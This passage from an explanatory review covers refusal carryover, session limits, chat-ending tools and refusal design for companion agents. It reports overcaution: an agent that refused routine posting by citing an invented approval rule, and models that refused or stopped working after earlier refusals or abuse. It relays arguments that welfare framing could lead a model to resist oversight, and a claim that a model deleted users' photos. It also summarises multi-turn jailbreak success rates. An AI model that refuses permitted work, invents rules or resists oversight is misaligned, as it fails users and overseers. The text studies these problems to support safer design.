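| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
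| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Five models became clearly less willing to answer, two became more willing, and the changes for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were too small to be sure of. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering. Opus 5 often granted part of the extreme request instead of refusing it outright, which may be one reason it became more willing. Carryover of refusal varies between models, so an operator has to test for it in the model it uses.

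On these questions, some of the drop may be unrelated to refusal. Jordan also tried opening with a harmless factual question. The models answered it, but all nine then answered the opinion question less often than in a new conversation. Haiku 4.5's answer rate fell to 0.3 percent after that opening too. Perhaps a factual exchange makes a request for an unsupported opinion seem more out of place.

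A second test avoided this problem. Six of the models received requests from public test collections that they had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A harmless first exchange now made little difference or slightly raised the chance of an answer, but a refused request from the same category still lowered it. Subtracting the published figures shows that the chance fell on all five models with at least 30 such requests, by between 5.5 and 27.8 points. Each request ran only once per condition, so the figures for individual models are rough.

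This is the best evidence that an earlier refused exchange can cause a later refusal, because Jordan kept the final request the same and controlled what came before it. However, the later refusal may be a response to the user's earlier suspicious request, or the model may be continuing its own pattern of refusing. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the earlier request and replacing the refusal with a neutral reply. The result would help an operator decide which text to delete.

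Carryover can also protect an agent. Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded in 54.7 percent of conversations overall but in only 6.6 percent of those where the model refused in its first response. Much of that gap could arise because a model is more likely to refuse an obviously harmful request at every turn. But Jordan also cites an experiment in which Wei and colleagues (2023) added made-up examples of refusals to the context, and attacks succeeded less often. An operator who removes every trace of past refusals may lose some of this protection.

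### An agent that stopped doing its job

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, described a case that fits this pattern. After 18 adversarial tests, an agent refused to do its routine posting, citing an approval rule that did not exist. When someone showed the agent its past work, it resumed posting, but it later refused again.

Carryover is a plausible explanation if text from the tests was still in the agent's context or memory. The eighteen attacks and the replies to them would have given the model many refusals to imitate, and the examples of past work would have given it a different pattern to follow for a while. The invented rule would then be a justification for the refusal, since language models readily produce reasons for what they have just written.

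The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one agent with no comparison, such as an identical copy that had not gone through the tests. The agent's instructions, its tools or ordinary randomness could also have caused the change. The account, which an AI system helped write, describes the agent's behaviour in terms of trauma, but a text predictor with 18 attacks in its context could behave the same way without having suffered. The word "trauma" could also lead an operator to comfort the agent when deleting some text might be enough.

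*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) also takes its main idea from psychology. Its evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the business prospects of other companies in detail, but when Lee asked for similar judgments about the model's own provider, it said it lacked the documents or the ability. Lee calls this learned incapacity, by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated failures they could not control. Lee states that the term describes only behaviour and implies nothing about the model's inner workings.

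The model's refusals varied with the subject of the question, which suggests a policy about that subject at least as much as a defensive state that built up over time. Lee also pressed the model hard, pointing out its contradictions and demanding explanations. The main examples of normal analysis come from turns 14 to 16 and the main refusals from turns 40 to 61, so the subject, the pressure and the length of the conversation changed together. The study covered one user and one model, and one person decided what counted as a refusal, so it is useful mainly as a source of questions for larger tests.

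Asking for the refused task in a new conversation can help tell a defensive agent from a restricted one. If the agent does the task, the earlier conversation probably caused the refusal. If it refuses again, the likely cause is its training, instructions or stored memory. Success in the new conversation doesn't prove that an attack caused the earlier refusal, because long interviews about a character's life also made models refuse more safe questions, even though nobody was attacking them.

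### Letting the user explain

Users can sometimes get an agent to help again after a refusal on their own. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and then explains that it is for a marketing course. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed, then counted how many the model supplied over a conversation of up to 12 turns, with another model playing the user.

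The first replies covered between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user later clarified the purpose, total coverage rose to between 37.0 and 75.2 percent. When the user only objected, reworded the request or made small talk, total coverage reached between 15.3 and 49.6 percent. Conversations that began with a flat refusal improved the most after a clarification, but changed little without one.

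Replies that followed an explanation of the user's purpose covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than each model's average reply. Those that followed a move to a related but safer subject covered 8.6 points more. When the user argued with the refusal or reworded the request, coverage was 7.1 points below average. This is roughly what we would expect from carryover, since the model gets more text about the disputed request and no new reason to answer it. Zheng and colleagues also report that replies to "I see, okay" or "let me think" scored about 15 points below average. They suggest that models become more cautious when a user disengages, but a simpler explanation is that such messages don't ask for anything.

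An attacker can also give a harmless explanation. In the conversations with clarifications, the share containing at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9 percent at the first turn to 12.2 percent overall for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4 to 65.0 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the increase comes from having more replies, but the difference between the two models is very large. Before an operator encourages users to explain themselves, it should check whether its model gives harmful replies after they do.

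Users also shouldn't have to justify harmless requests after a refusal. Someone who wanted help with a birthday toast has no hidden purpose to clarify, and a distressed user is more likely to argue or give up than to explain calmly. The operator therefore needs ways to help the agent recover that don't depend on the user.

### Changing the subject or the context

Changing the subject is the least disruptive option. In the shuffled conversations that Simhi and colleagues ran, models were only slightly more likely to refuse after a refusal than after other replies, which is consistent with this approach. But the models were not recovering from an attack, and the similarity of the questions makes the result harder to interpret. Jordan's experiment gives a reason for caution, because Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused questions about one kind of institution after an extreme request about another,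 when only the subject had changed and not the kind of request. Moving from disputed opinions to a recipe or a story might work better, although neither study tested that directly.

A fresh context has stronger support. Jordan's comparison between new conversations and those with an earlier refusal effectively tests it, and five of the nine models answered more often in the new ones. Its effect on an agent that has been through a long attack is untested, but it should help because the model can't continue a pattern that isn't in its input. Some of the pattern returns, however, if the software carries over a summary of the agent's repeated refusals of this user, or if the agent has saved a note about them in long-term memory.

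Starting a fresh context can erase a companion chatbot user's whole evening of conversation, including the parts unrelated to the attack. Removing only the attack text would preserve the rest. Anthropic similarly tells developers in its documentation that after one of its classifiers stops a reply, they must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. That advice is about a filter that rechecks the conversation, so it doesn't show that deletion cures carryover in the model itself. Still, both problems come from text that stays in the context, so the same deletion might address both.

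Until someone separates the effect of the request from that of the refusal, it is safer to remove both. Deleting only the refusal would leave an unanswered harmful request in the context, which could be worse. The software should also delete both from summaries and long-term memory, but keep a copy so that staff can restore anything harmless a classifier has removed. For example, a user who told a companion about being called a slur would be hurt to find this missing from the companion's memory.

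Deletion also helps attackers because it removes the model's record of their earlier attempts. If the context were cleared after every refusal, they could try as many times as they liked, starting fresh each time. The operator can avoid this by keeping a record outside the model's context, for example as a running risk score that decays over time. The operator could use the score to tighten the filters temporarily without giving the model pages of refusals to imitate. No published test covers deletion combined with an external record, so an operator would have to measure both attacks and false refusals before relying on it.

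The only evidence for showing an agent examples of its normal work is the Cloud Security Alliance case, where the improvement did not last. That would be expected if the attack text was still present, because it would keep influencing the agent alongside the examples. Good examples may work better if the attack text is deleted first.

Operators have to attack their agents to find weaknesses, but they should run these adversarial tests on a copy with separate context, memory and accounts, and discard the copy afterwards. Nothing from the tests can then reach the agent that users talk to, unless the two share a memory store. This precaution is also untested, but it takes little effort and follows directly from how context works.

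Before the operator discards the attacked copy, testers can give it twenty ordinary tasks, such as the birthday toast, and give the same tasks to a copy that nobody has attacked. If the attacked copy refuses more of them, the operator has found carryover and can try each remedy on that copy before any user encounters the problem.

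## Ending, pausing or limiting the conversation

Clearing the context removes old attacks and the refusals that followed them. An operator can do this by capping the length of every conversation or by letting the model close a conversation that has turned abusive. The model can also write that it is pausing or leaving. These measures can protect the model from sustained solicitation, but they also stop it from talking, as happened when Zo left chats about religion.

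### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people were using the search tool for "social entertainment", and a few chats had lasted two hours.

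In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 chat turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic with an empty context. This time the company gave only confusion as the reason. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages.

The 1 percent figure makes the five-turn cap sound milder than it was. It counts only chats of 50 or more messages, or 25 turns if replies count as messages, so it doesn't show how many chats ran past five turns. Those long chats also held more than 1 percent of all messages. If the average chat had eight messages, for example, they held at least 6 percent. The cap was only a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble.

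Users objected, and within days Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the original limit to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring back longer chats. It also planned to let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. By June the cap was 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Thirty turns was twice the length that had caused trouble in February, so Microsoft had presumably either improved the model or decided that an occasional rude reply was a smaller problem than the cap.

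### What a length limit prevents

A session limit works against anything that builds up in the context, whatever its subject or wording. It cuts short the gradual erosion that Salmani and Lewis measured. It should also help with the opposite problem, where some models became over-cautious after a long, friendly interview.

Five turns are still enough for many attacks. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, simulated patients who adapted to the chatbot's replies caused a breach after 4.64 turns on average. Salmani and Lewis found that most of the decline in safety had happened by the sixth reply. A limit short enough to prevent most of this decline would therefore be far too short for a companion chatbot.

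A session limit also does little to stop repeated attempts. If a model refuses correctly 95 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, a user who makes five attempts has about a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A user who uses all 50 of a day's turns on the same request, across ten new sessions, has about a 92 percent chance. The daily cap matters more here, but it works only if people can't easily open another account.

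Turn limits do the most harm to people with a reason to talk for a long time. A troll cut off at turn 5 loses nothing by starting again, but someone telling a companion about a death in the family has to explain everything from the beginning, and a storytelling agent might not finish one scene. A saved summary would help in both cases, but it could bring back some of the manipulation the limit was supposed to remove.

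Short conversation limits suit products whose conversations have natural breaks, such as a search engine. They would also make sense for AI toys, since the talking bear Kumma gave its most explicit answers in longer conversations and a child doesn't need to talk to a toy for an hour.

China's draft rules of December 2025 take a milder approach to long sessions. They would require chatbots that simulate a personality and engage users emotionally to show a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use (Sofi, 2026, *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*). Users can keep talking after the reminder, so it barely disturbs contented users but gives no protection against persistent ones.

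### Claude's ability to end a chat

Anthropic's approach depends on what happens in the conversation rather than how long it lasts. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a tool that lets the model close a chat in the company's consumer products. Anthropic tells Claude to use it only when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks Claude to end the chat. Claude is not supposed to use the tool if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

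After Claude closes a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it but can start another immediately and continue any other chats. The user can also edit an earlier message to continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic added this option because people might otherwise lose long conversations that were important to them.

Branching from a point before the abuse leaves both the abuse and the refusals out of the new context, much like the selective deletion that might help an agent recover from an attack. But an attacker can also branch from just before the last refusal and try something else. Branching makes persistence more tedious but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

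The feature also seems hard to trigger. A journalist tried to do so for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting. One attempt is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, even when discussing highly controversial subjects. The announcement gave no figures for how often Claude ends chats or how often it does so by mistake.

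For companion agents, the exemption for people at risk is essential but difficult to apply. Someone in despair may insult a companion for an hour, and the model has to recognise that the person is in danger. In one of the conversations run by Lu and colleagues, Qwen missed a possible allusion to suicide from a user who wasn't even hostile. An attacker could pretend to be in danger to keep a chat open, but the agent's other guardrails would still apply, and closing the chat on someone who really is in danger is much worse than leaving it open for an attacker.

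### A rule against cruelty to models

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in force since 12 November, also addresses abusive behaviour towards the company's models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic prohibits "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty, but only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research are exempt. CBS asked what counts as abusive or cruel and got no immediate reply.

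The exemption for dark themes matters for storytelling agents because a user whose character torments another in a horror story does not break the rule. The condition about purpose also excludes much sustained solicitation. For example, a recruiter who wants an agent to endorse a doctrine has a purpose, however bad, so Anthropic would have to rely on its other rules. The tool for ending chats is broader, since Anthropic designed it for persistent harmful requests as well as abuse.

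Ending conversations is still the "primary enforcement mechanism", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic bans ‘needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to warn people it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would terminate someone's access over rudeness to a chatbot.

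The policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, which would include a companion app. But those apps may not have the tool for ending chats. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) mentions it only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. A company that builds a companion app on Claude would probably have to design its own way to end a chat, including the attempts to redirect the conversation and the exemption for users at risk.

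### The welfare argument and its critics

Anthropic developed the tool mainly for the sake of the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model's preferences. The model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. When it could end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones, mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for their own sake. It regards the ability to leave as an easy precaution in case Claude does.

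These tests are better evidence of how Claude behaves than of what it feels, if it feels anything. Safety training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests, and its training text includes many descriptions of people upset by abuse. A model with no feelings could therefore produce the same results. Nautilus reports that few scientists believe current chatbots can experience pain or distress, even if they won't rule it out entirely.

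Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks the precaution itself is dangerous. He argues that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may have rights, which would make a more capable system harder to control. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly worries that if text about the new rule enters later training data, Claude may learn to act as though it has moral standing and resist some forms of human oversight. Anthropic could test whether this happens by comparing models trained with and without such text.

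Suleyman also argues that treating chatbots this way encourages people to believe they are conscious, and so contributes to delusions and dependence. This objection is particularly strong for companions, because their users can feel guilt and grief even when they know the companion is artificial. An agent that says it is leaving because the user hurt it would make this worse. The operator can avoid the problem by displaying a notice that the app closed the chat after repeated abuse, which doesn't imply that the companion has feelings.

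In Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge raises another objection, that technology companies will moderate violence against AI before they moderate violence against women and minorities. A company can do both, but a companion app would deserve this criticism if it ended chats over insults to the agent while letting the agent insult women.

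Some arguments for the rule don't depend on the model having feelings. Seth, despite his concern about training data, thinks abusing chatbots would be bad for people's own psychology, an idea Nautilus traces to Kant. Cameron Berg, who runs the AI research institute Reciprocal, calls such abuse a bad social habit. Adnan Masood of the technology company UST worries that hostile conversations will end up in training data and teach later models to treat hostility as normal. Berg also led a preprint suggesting that at least one model, in an internally simulated state of pain, can be driven to harm users in small ways, such as deleting their photos.

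These are reasons to discourage cruelty, but they don't show that closing a chat makes anyone less cruel. A user who immediately starts a new chat gets at least as much practice at abuse.

### Eight models under rising abuse

Models without a tool for ending a conversation can still write that they will not continue. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this when a hostile user wants something harmless. In July 2026 they ran 448 five-turn conversations with eight commercial models. The tasks involved coding, facts, planning and writing, half in English and half in Chinese.

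Each model had 48 conversations in which the user became increasingly abusive. The user began with a neutral request, then became frustrated, insulting and personally abusive, and kept up the abuse in the fifth message. In another eight conversations per model, the user stayed frustrated but made no personal insults.

Three other models judged each reply separately, and the majority decided. A reply that offered to resume later or in another chat didn't count as hard disengagement, and neither did "I will help if you stop insulting me". Soft withdrawal covered every other visible step back. The judges also recorded whether the reply offered further help, whether it contained any actual work on a task, and whether it objected to the user's tone. These are the results for the fifth reply in the 48 conversations with rising abuse:

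| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did task work | Objected to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
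| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Chance can't explain the differences between models in hard disengagement. Guey and colleagues shuffled the model names among matched conversations 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones. Gemini also remained the model most likely to leave when the researchers removed any one of the eight sets of prompts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never disengaged hard and did some task work in 38 of its 48 final replies, whereas the later GPT-5.6 Sol disengaged hard 15 times and did some task work in only 12. A companion company that updates to a newer model could therefore find that its agent has started disengaging from users. It would need to repeat this kind of test with every new version.

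None of the 384 conversations with rising abuse contained a hard disengagement in the first three turns, but there were 4 at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. The abuse got worse as the conversations got longer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In the conversations with constant frustration, there was 1 hard disengagement in 64 final replies, compared with 11 in 96 when the abuse increased on the same tasks. This suggests that models react more to personal abuse than to annoyance, but the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

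Language made little difference overall. The models disengaged hard in 30 of 192 English conversations and 32 of 192 Chinese ones, though some did so more often in English and others in Chinese.

### Offering help without giving it

Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both offered further help in all 48 final replies, but Grok did some task work in 44 of them and Fable in only 7. Fable typically objected to the user's tone, stopped working and invited the user to come back. The two models would score equally on availability alone, although a user who needed code fixed would get much more from Grok.

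The judges checked only that a reply contained something substantive, so the work may have been poor. They also saw one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't always tell whether the work belonged to the original task.

An offer to resume is still useful because it tells the user what to do next, and a user who has calmed down can accept it in the following message. When Gemini left a conversation, it typically said so in a short statement that didn't mention the abuse. A user who got this reply would not learn what had gone wrong or how to continue.

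In these tests, hard disengagement was only text. The researchers kept sending messages after the four early departures, and in three of those conversations the next reply was not another hard disengagement. Unless the software closes the chat, a user can often get past "I will not continue" by typing something else. Hard disengagement through text alone is therefore a weak defence against a persistent attacker, though a less persistent person may believe the message and leave.

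The figures for hard disengagement are more reliable than those for soft withdrawal. When people labelled a sample of the replies, the F1 score for agreement between their labels and the judges', where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.84 for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. Soft withdrawal is a broad category, ranging from a complete pause to a change of subject. At least 10 of Grok's 14 soft withdrawals must also have contained task work, since only 4 of its 48 replies had none.

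### Withdrawal from a companion

Guey and colleagues gave the models no companion persona or other instructions of their own, and the user wanted ordinary help. A coding assistant can stop responding to insults and keep fixing the code, but a companion chat often has no task apart from the conversation. Fable's pattern of pausing and offering to resume might therefore feel much more like abandonment coming from a companion.

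Five turns are also very few for a relationship that may last months. The tests can't show whether a companion would continue through more abuse from a familiar user, or stop sooner because the abuse had happened before. They also used insults rather than sustained requests for harmful content, so a model that kept working through the abuse, as Grok did, might also give in when the user wants something hateful. An operator would need to test the same model under both insults and sustained harmful requests.

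Storytelling agents can pause the story without ending the conversation, an option the experiment didn't cover. A narrator can stop a scene, speak briefly out of character and offer to continue from an earlier point. This would work poorly on a live stream, where one troll could interrupt the show for thousands of people, so muting the troll would make more sense there.

When an operator needs to end a companion chat, the safest trigger is a series of refused demands, because neither a long conversation nor a single classifier flag is good evidence of an attack. A pause of a few minutes should come before anything longer. Meta AI locked accounts for 24 hours, often over a harmless opening message, and the same kind of mistake could cut off a companion user for a day. The app should also say when and how the user can return, and keep the companion's ordinary memories in the meantime. No published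 study has tested these measures together, and some attackers would wait out the pause.

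## Replies that refuse a demand and keep the conversation going

For most users who run into a limit, a companion could decline the one request and keep talking, as people do. It would not need to pause or close the chat. Many agents refuse badly. They change the subject without saying why, show only a crisis number, or switch abruptly from a warm tone to a cold one.

### What sudden coldness costs users

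The best-documented case is Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for everyone. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that used to play along now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why, or how long it would last. Some wrote on Reddit that they felt heartbroken or sexually rejected, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back.

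*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts on Replika's Reddit forum that dealt with mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent after the update. That is a fivefold increase, but still fewer than one post in 150. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the increase reflects distress over the lost feature and how much reflects the alarm that spread through the forum about it.

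De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika's Reddit forums, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The researchers don't treat this group as typical. They explain users' grief as a loss of identity, meaning that users feel their original companion has gone. On this account, a companion that suddenly became colder would cause similar grief even if no sexual feature were involved. A refusal in an unfamiliar voice may therefore hurt more than the same refusal from a character the user still recognises.

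Some clinicians also worry about abrupt endings. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) compares a chatbot that stops responding when suicide comes up to a psychotherapist who walks out of the room. The evidence is indirect. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, though they may have been doing worse already, and unplanned disconnections on crisis lines can interrupt attempts to calm someone down. Morrin accepts that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. Still, it is a good reason not to let a canned crisis message end the conversation, because someone in danger may need a reply to what they just said as well as a crisis line number.

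Character.AI later tightened its rules more broadly, and from 25 November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). In WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, 13-year-old Olga Lopez said she was losing her memories with the bots. Some posters studied by Namvarpour and colleagues supported stronger protection for minors but objected to rules that removed emotional support and creative play along with sexual content.

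404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry posts by Character.AI users in 2026. One user called the new model "lobotomized", a word Replika's users had also used. But Character.AI had introduced advertisements, usage limits, age checks and a new model along with its new filters, so we can't attribute the anger to the filters alone.

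*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, also found dissatisfaction after platforms seemed to tighten their role-play rules. Several posters stressed that they did not understand the model updates or moderation policies. A clear explanation would have answered that part of the complaint, though it would not have restored what they had lost.

### The case for tightening

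The companies had strong reasons to restrict their bots. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) collects complaints about uninvited sexual behaviour by Replika, including reports that this often continued after users said they were minors. In *Technically Love*, about a fifth of the posts described risky or unwanted behaviour by the bots, so the people who complain about restrictions also complain when there are too few.

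In a more serious case, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after talking to a Character.AI character that had told him to "come home" to it. Straight Arrow News also reports an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which Character.AI helped with requests about targets and weapons 83.3 percent of the time. The problem extends beyond Character.AI. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes. Chatbots facilitated violence in a third of the conversations that involved violent thoughts. Ordinary users' conversations would presumably look better, but guardrails most need to protect users like those in the analysis.

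All this justifies firm limits, but not necessarily sudden ones. In Fortune (2025), Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young users who had become dependent.

The ban also sent some teenagers to other platforms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found small developers recruiting them on Reddit. One developer, Dennis Colley, said "You'd be stupid not to", and said his platform's core users were roughly 16 to 25. A ban does little to protect a 16-year-old who moves to a platform with weaker guardrails because of it.

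### Identical refusals and dead ends

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle users who defend bad behaviour and get angrier. They took 298 conversations from a public dataset, on topics from serious crimes to small talk, and had GPT-4o write a psychological profile of the user in each. One user had broken something in a shop, left without paying, and saw no reason to care.

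A language model then played these users. In half the conversations it followed an emotional plan in which the user began detached, became judgmental and then angry, challenged the agent directly, and finally withdrew. In the other half it had only the profile. Five models were tested as the agent, for a total of 2,980 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the breakdowns. Three people checked a sample of 100 and, by majority vote, judged 92 percent of its labels appropriate.

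GPT-4o, the best of the five, broke down in 64 percent of conversations without the emotional plan and 77 percent with it. The table shows how often each kind of breakdown occurred in three of the models under the plan. Emotional-Llama is a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training in emotional support.

| What the agent did | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Emotional-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a rigid refusal | 10% | 29% | 54% |
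| Missed the user's rising anger | 51% | 61% | 77% |
| Offered formulaic sympathy | 26% | 32% | 60% |
| Contradicted its earlier advice | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| Agreed that the harm was minor | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Avoided the question of responsibility | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| Moralised in general terms | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| Gave up empathy for firmness, or the reverse | 68% | 84% | 79% |

The extra training in emotional support didn't prevent repetitive refusals. Emotional-Llama fell into them nearly twice as often as the model it came from.

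In one example, a user asks why they should care when the shop has insurance, and the agent answers that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. The user objects that nobody got hurt, and the agent repeats its answer. Deng and colleagues call this an "interactional dead end", where the user escalates or gives up while the agent keeps giving the same reply.

That description is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the repetition caused the escalation, because the plan told users to escalate regardless of what the agent said. Repeated refusals were also no more common with the plan than without it in any of the five models, so they look more like a fixed pattern than a response to anger.

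The researchers propose treating a refusal as the start of a repair. The agent acknowledges the user's position, states the limit, and offers a next step. In the broken-goods example, it could say that owning up is embarrassing, that leaving without telling anyone was still wrong, and that it can help write a message to the shop.

The acknowledgement is the risky part of the sequence. GPT-4o agreed that the harm was minor in 9 percent of conversations without the emotional plan and 17 percent with it. An agent should therefore acknowledge the embarrassment without agreeing that the harm doesn't matter. Deng and colleagues based the sequence on how people refuse each other and did not test it on a chatbot. Their models are also old, so current ones may break down less often.

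### Rewarding safe replies instead of refusals

OpenAI has trained its models to give something like these replies since GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Small changes in wording could flip the decision. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave full technical details about igniting a firework material when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

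Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a polite refusal with a reason and an alternative. Further training then gives each reply a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear explanation of the refusal.

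These invented scores show the effect when a user asks for a persuasive, hateful speech in a story:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole speech | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says only that it can't help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Writes the scene with some of the speech | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Declines the speech and writes the crowd's reaction | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the two scores were added, the full speech would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which would do little to steer the model toward either. Multiplying them gives the harmful speech a score of zero, however well written it is, and the bare refusal a score close to zero.

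Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe overall on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among malicious requests, it did better on hate but slightly worse on crime.

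The helpfulness gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could raise its score from 1 to 2 by adding safety education or general well-being advice to a bare refusal. Human reviews make the result more convincing. On 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal behaviour, reviewers found the new model's reply more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30 percent of the time, with the rest ties. They rated 90 percent of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's.

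The new models' failures were usually less severe. Among unsafe replies to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of those from GPT-5's reasoning version carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. The graders also scored only single replies, so it is unclear how well safe completions hold up when a user keeps repeating a demand.

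### Steering refusals towards alternatives

The operator of an open model can try to get the same effect without retraining it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses two steering directions, each the difference between two sets of average activations.

To find the direction for refusing, the researchers compared harmful requests that the model had refused with harmful requests that it had answered. To find the direction for offering an alternative, they told the model to refuse the same requests in two ways, either in a single sentence or with a reason and a safe suggestion, and compared the results. They then removed any part of the second direction that overlapped with the first.

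The software steers only when the model's activations already lean towards refusing, which leaves most harmless requests alone. The strengths change as the model writes:

λ_refuse(*i*) = λ_refuse(0) × (1 − √(*i*/*T*))

λ_alternative(*i*) = λ_alternative(0) × (1 + √(*i*/*T*))

Here *i* is the number of tokens written so far and *T* is the maximum, 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths start at 1.5 for refusing and 1.0 for alternatives. After 128 tokens, they are 0.75 for refusing and 1.5 for alternatives, so the reply opens with a refusal and then turns towards something useful.

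The results cover four collections of harmful requests. The last row follows from the published figures.

| | Llama-3.1, unsteered | Llama-3.1, steered | Qwen2.5, unsteered | Qwen2.5, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Alternatives that were unsafe | 8.6% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Replies with a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
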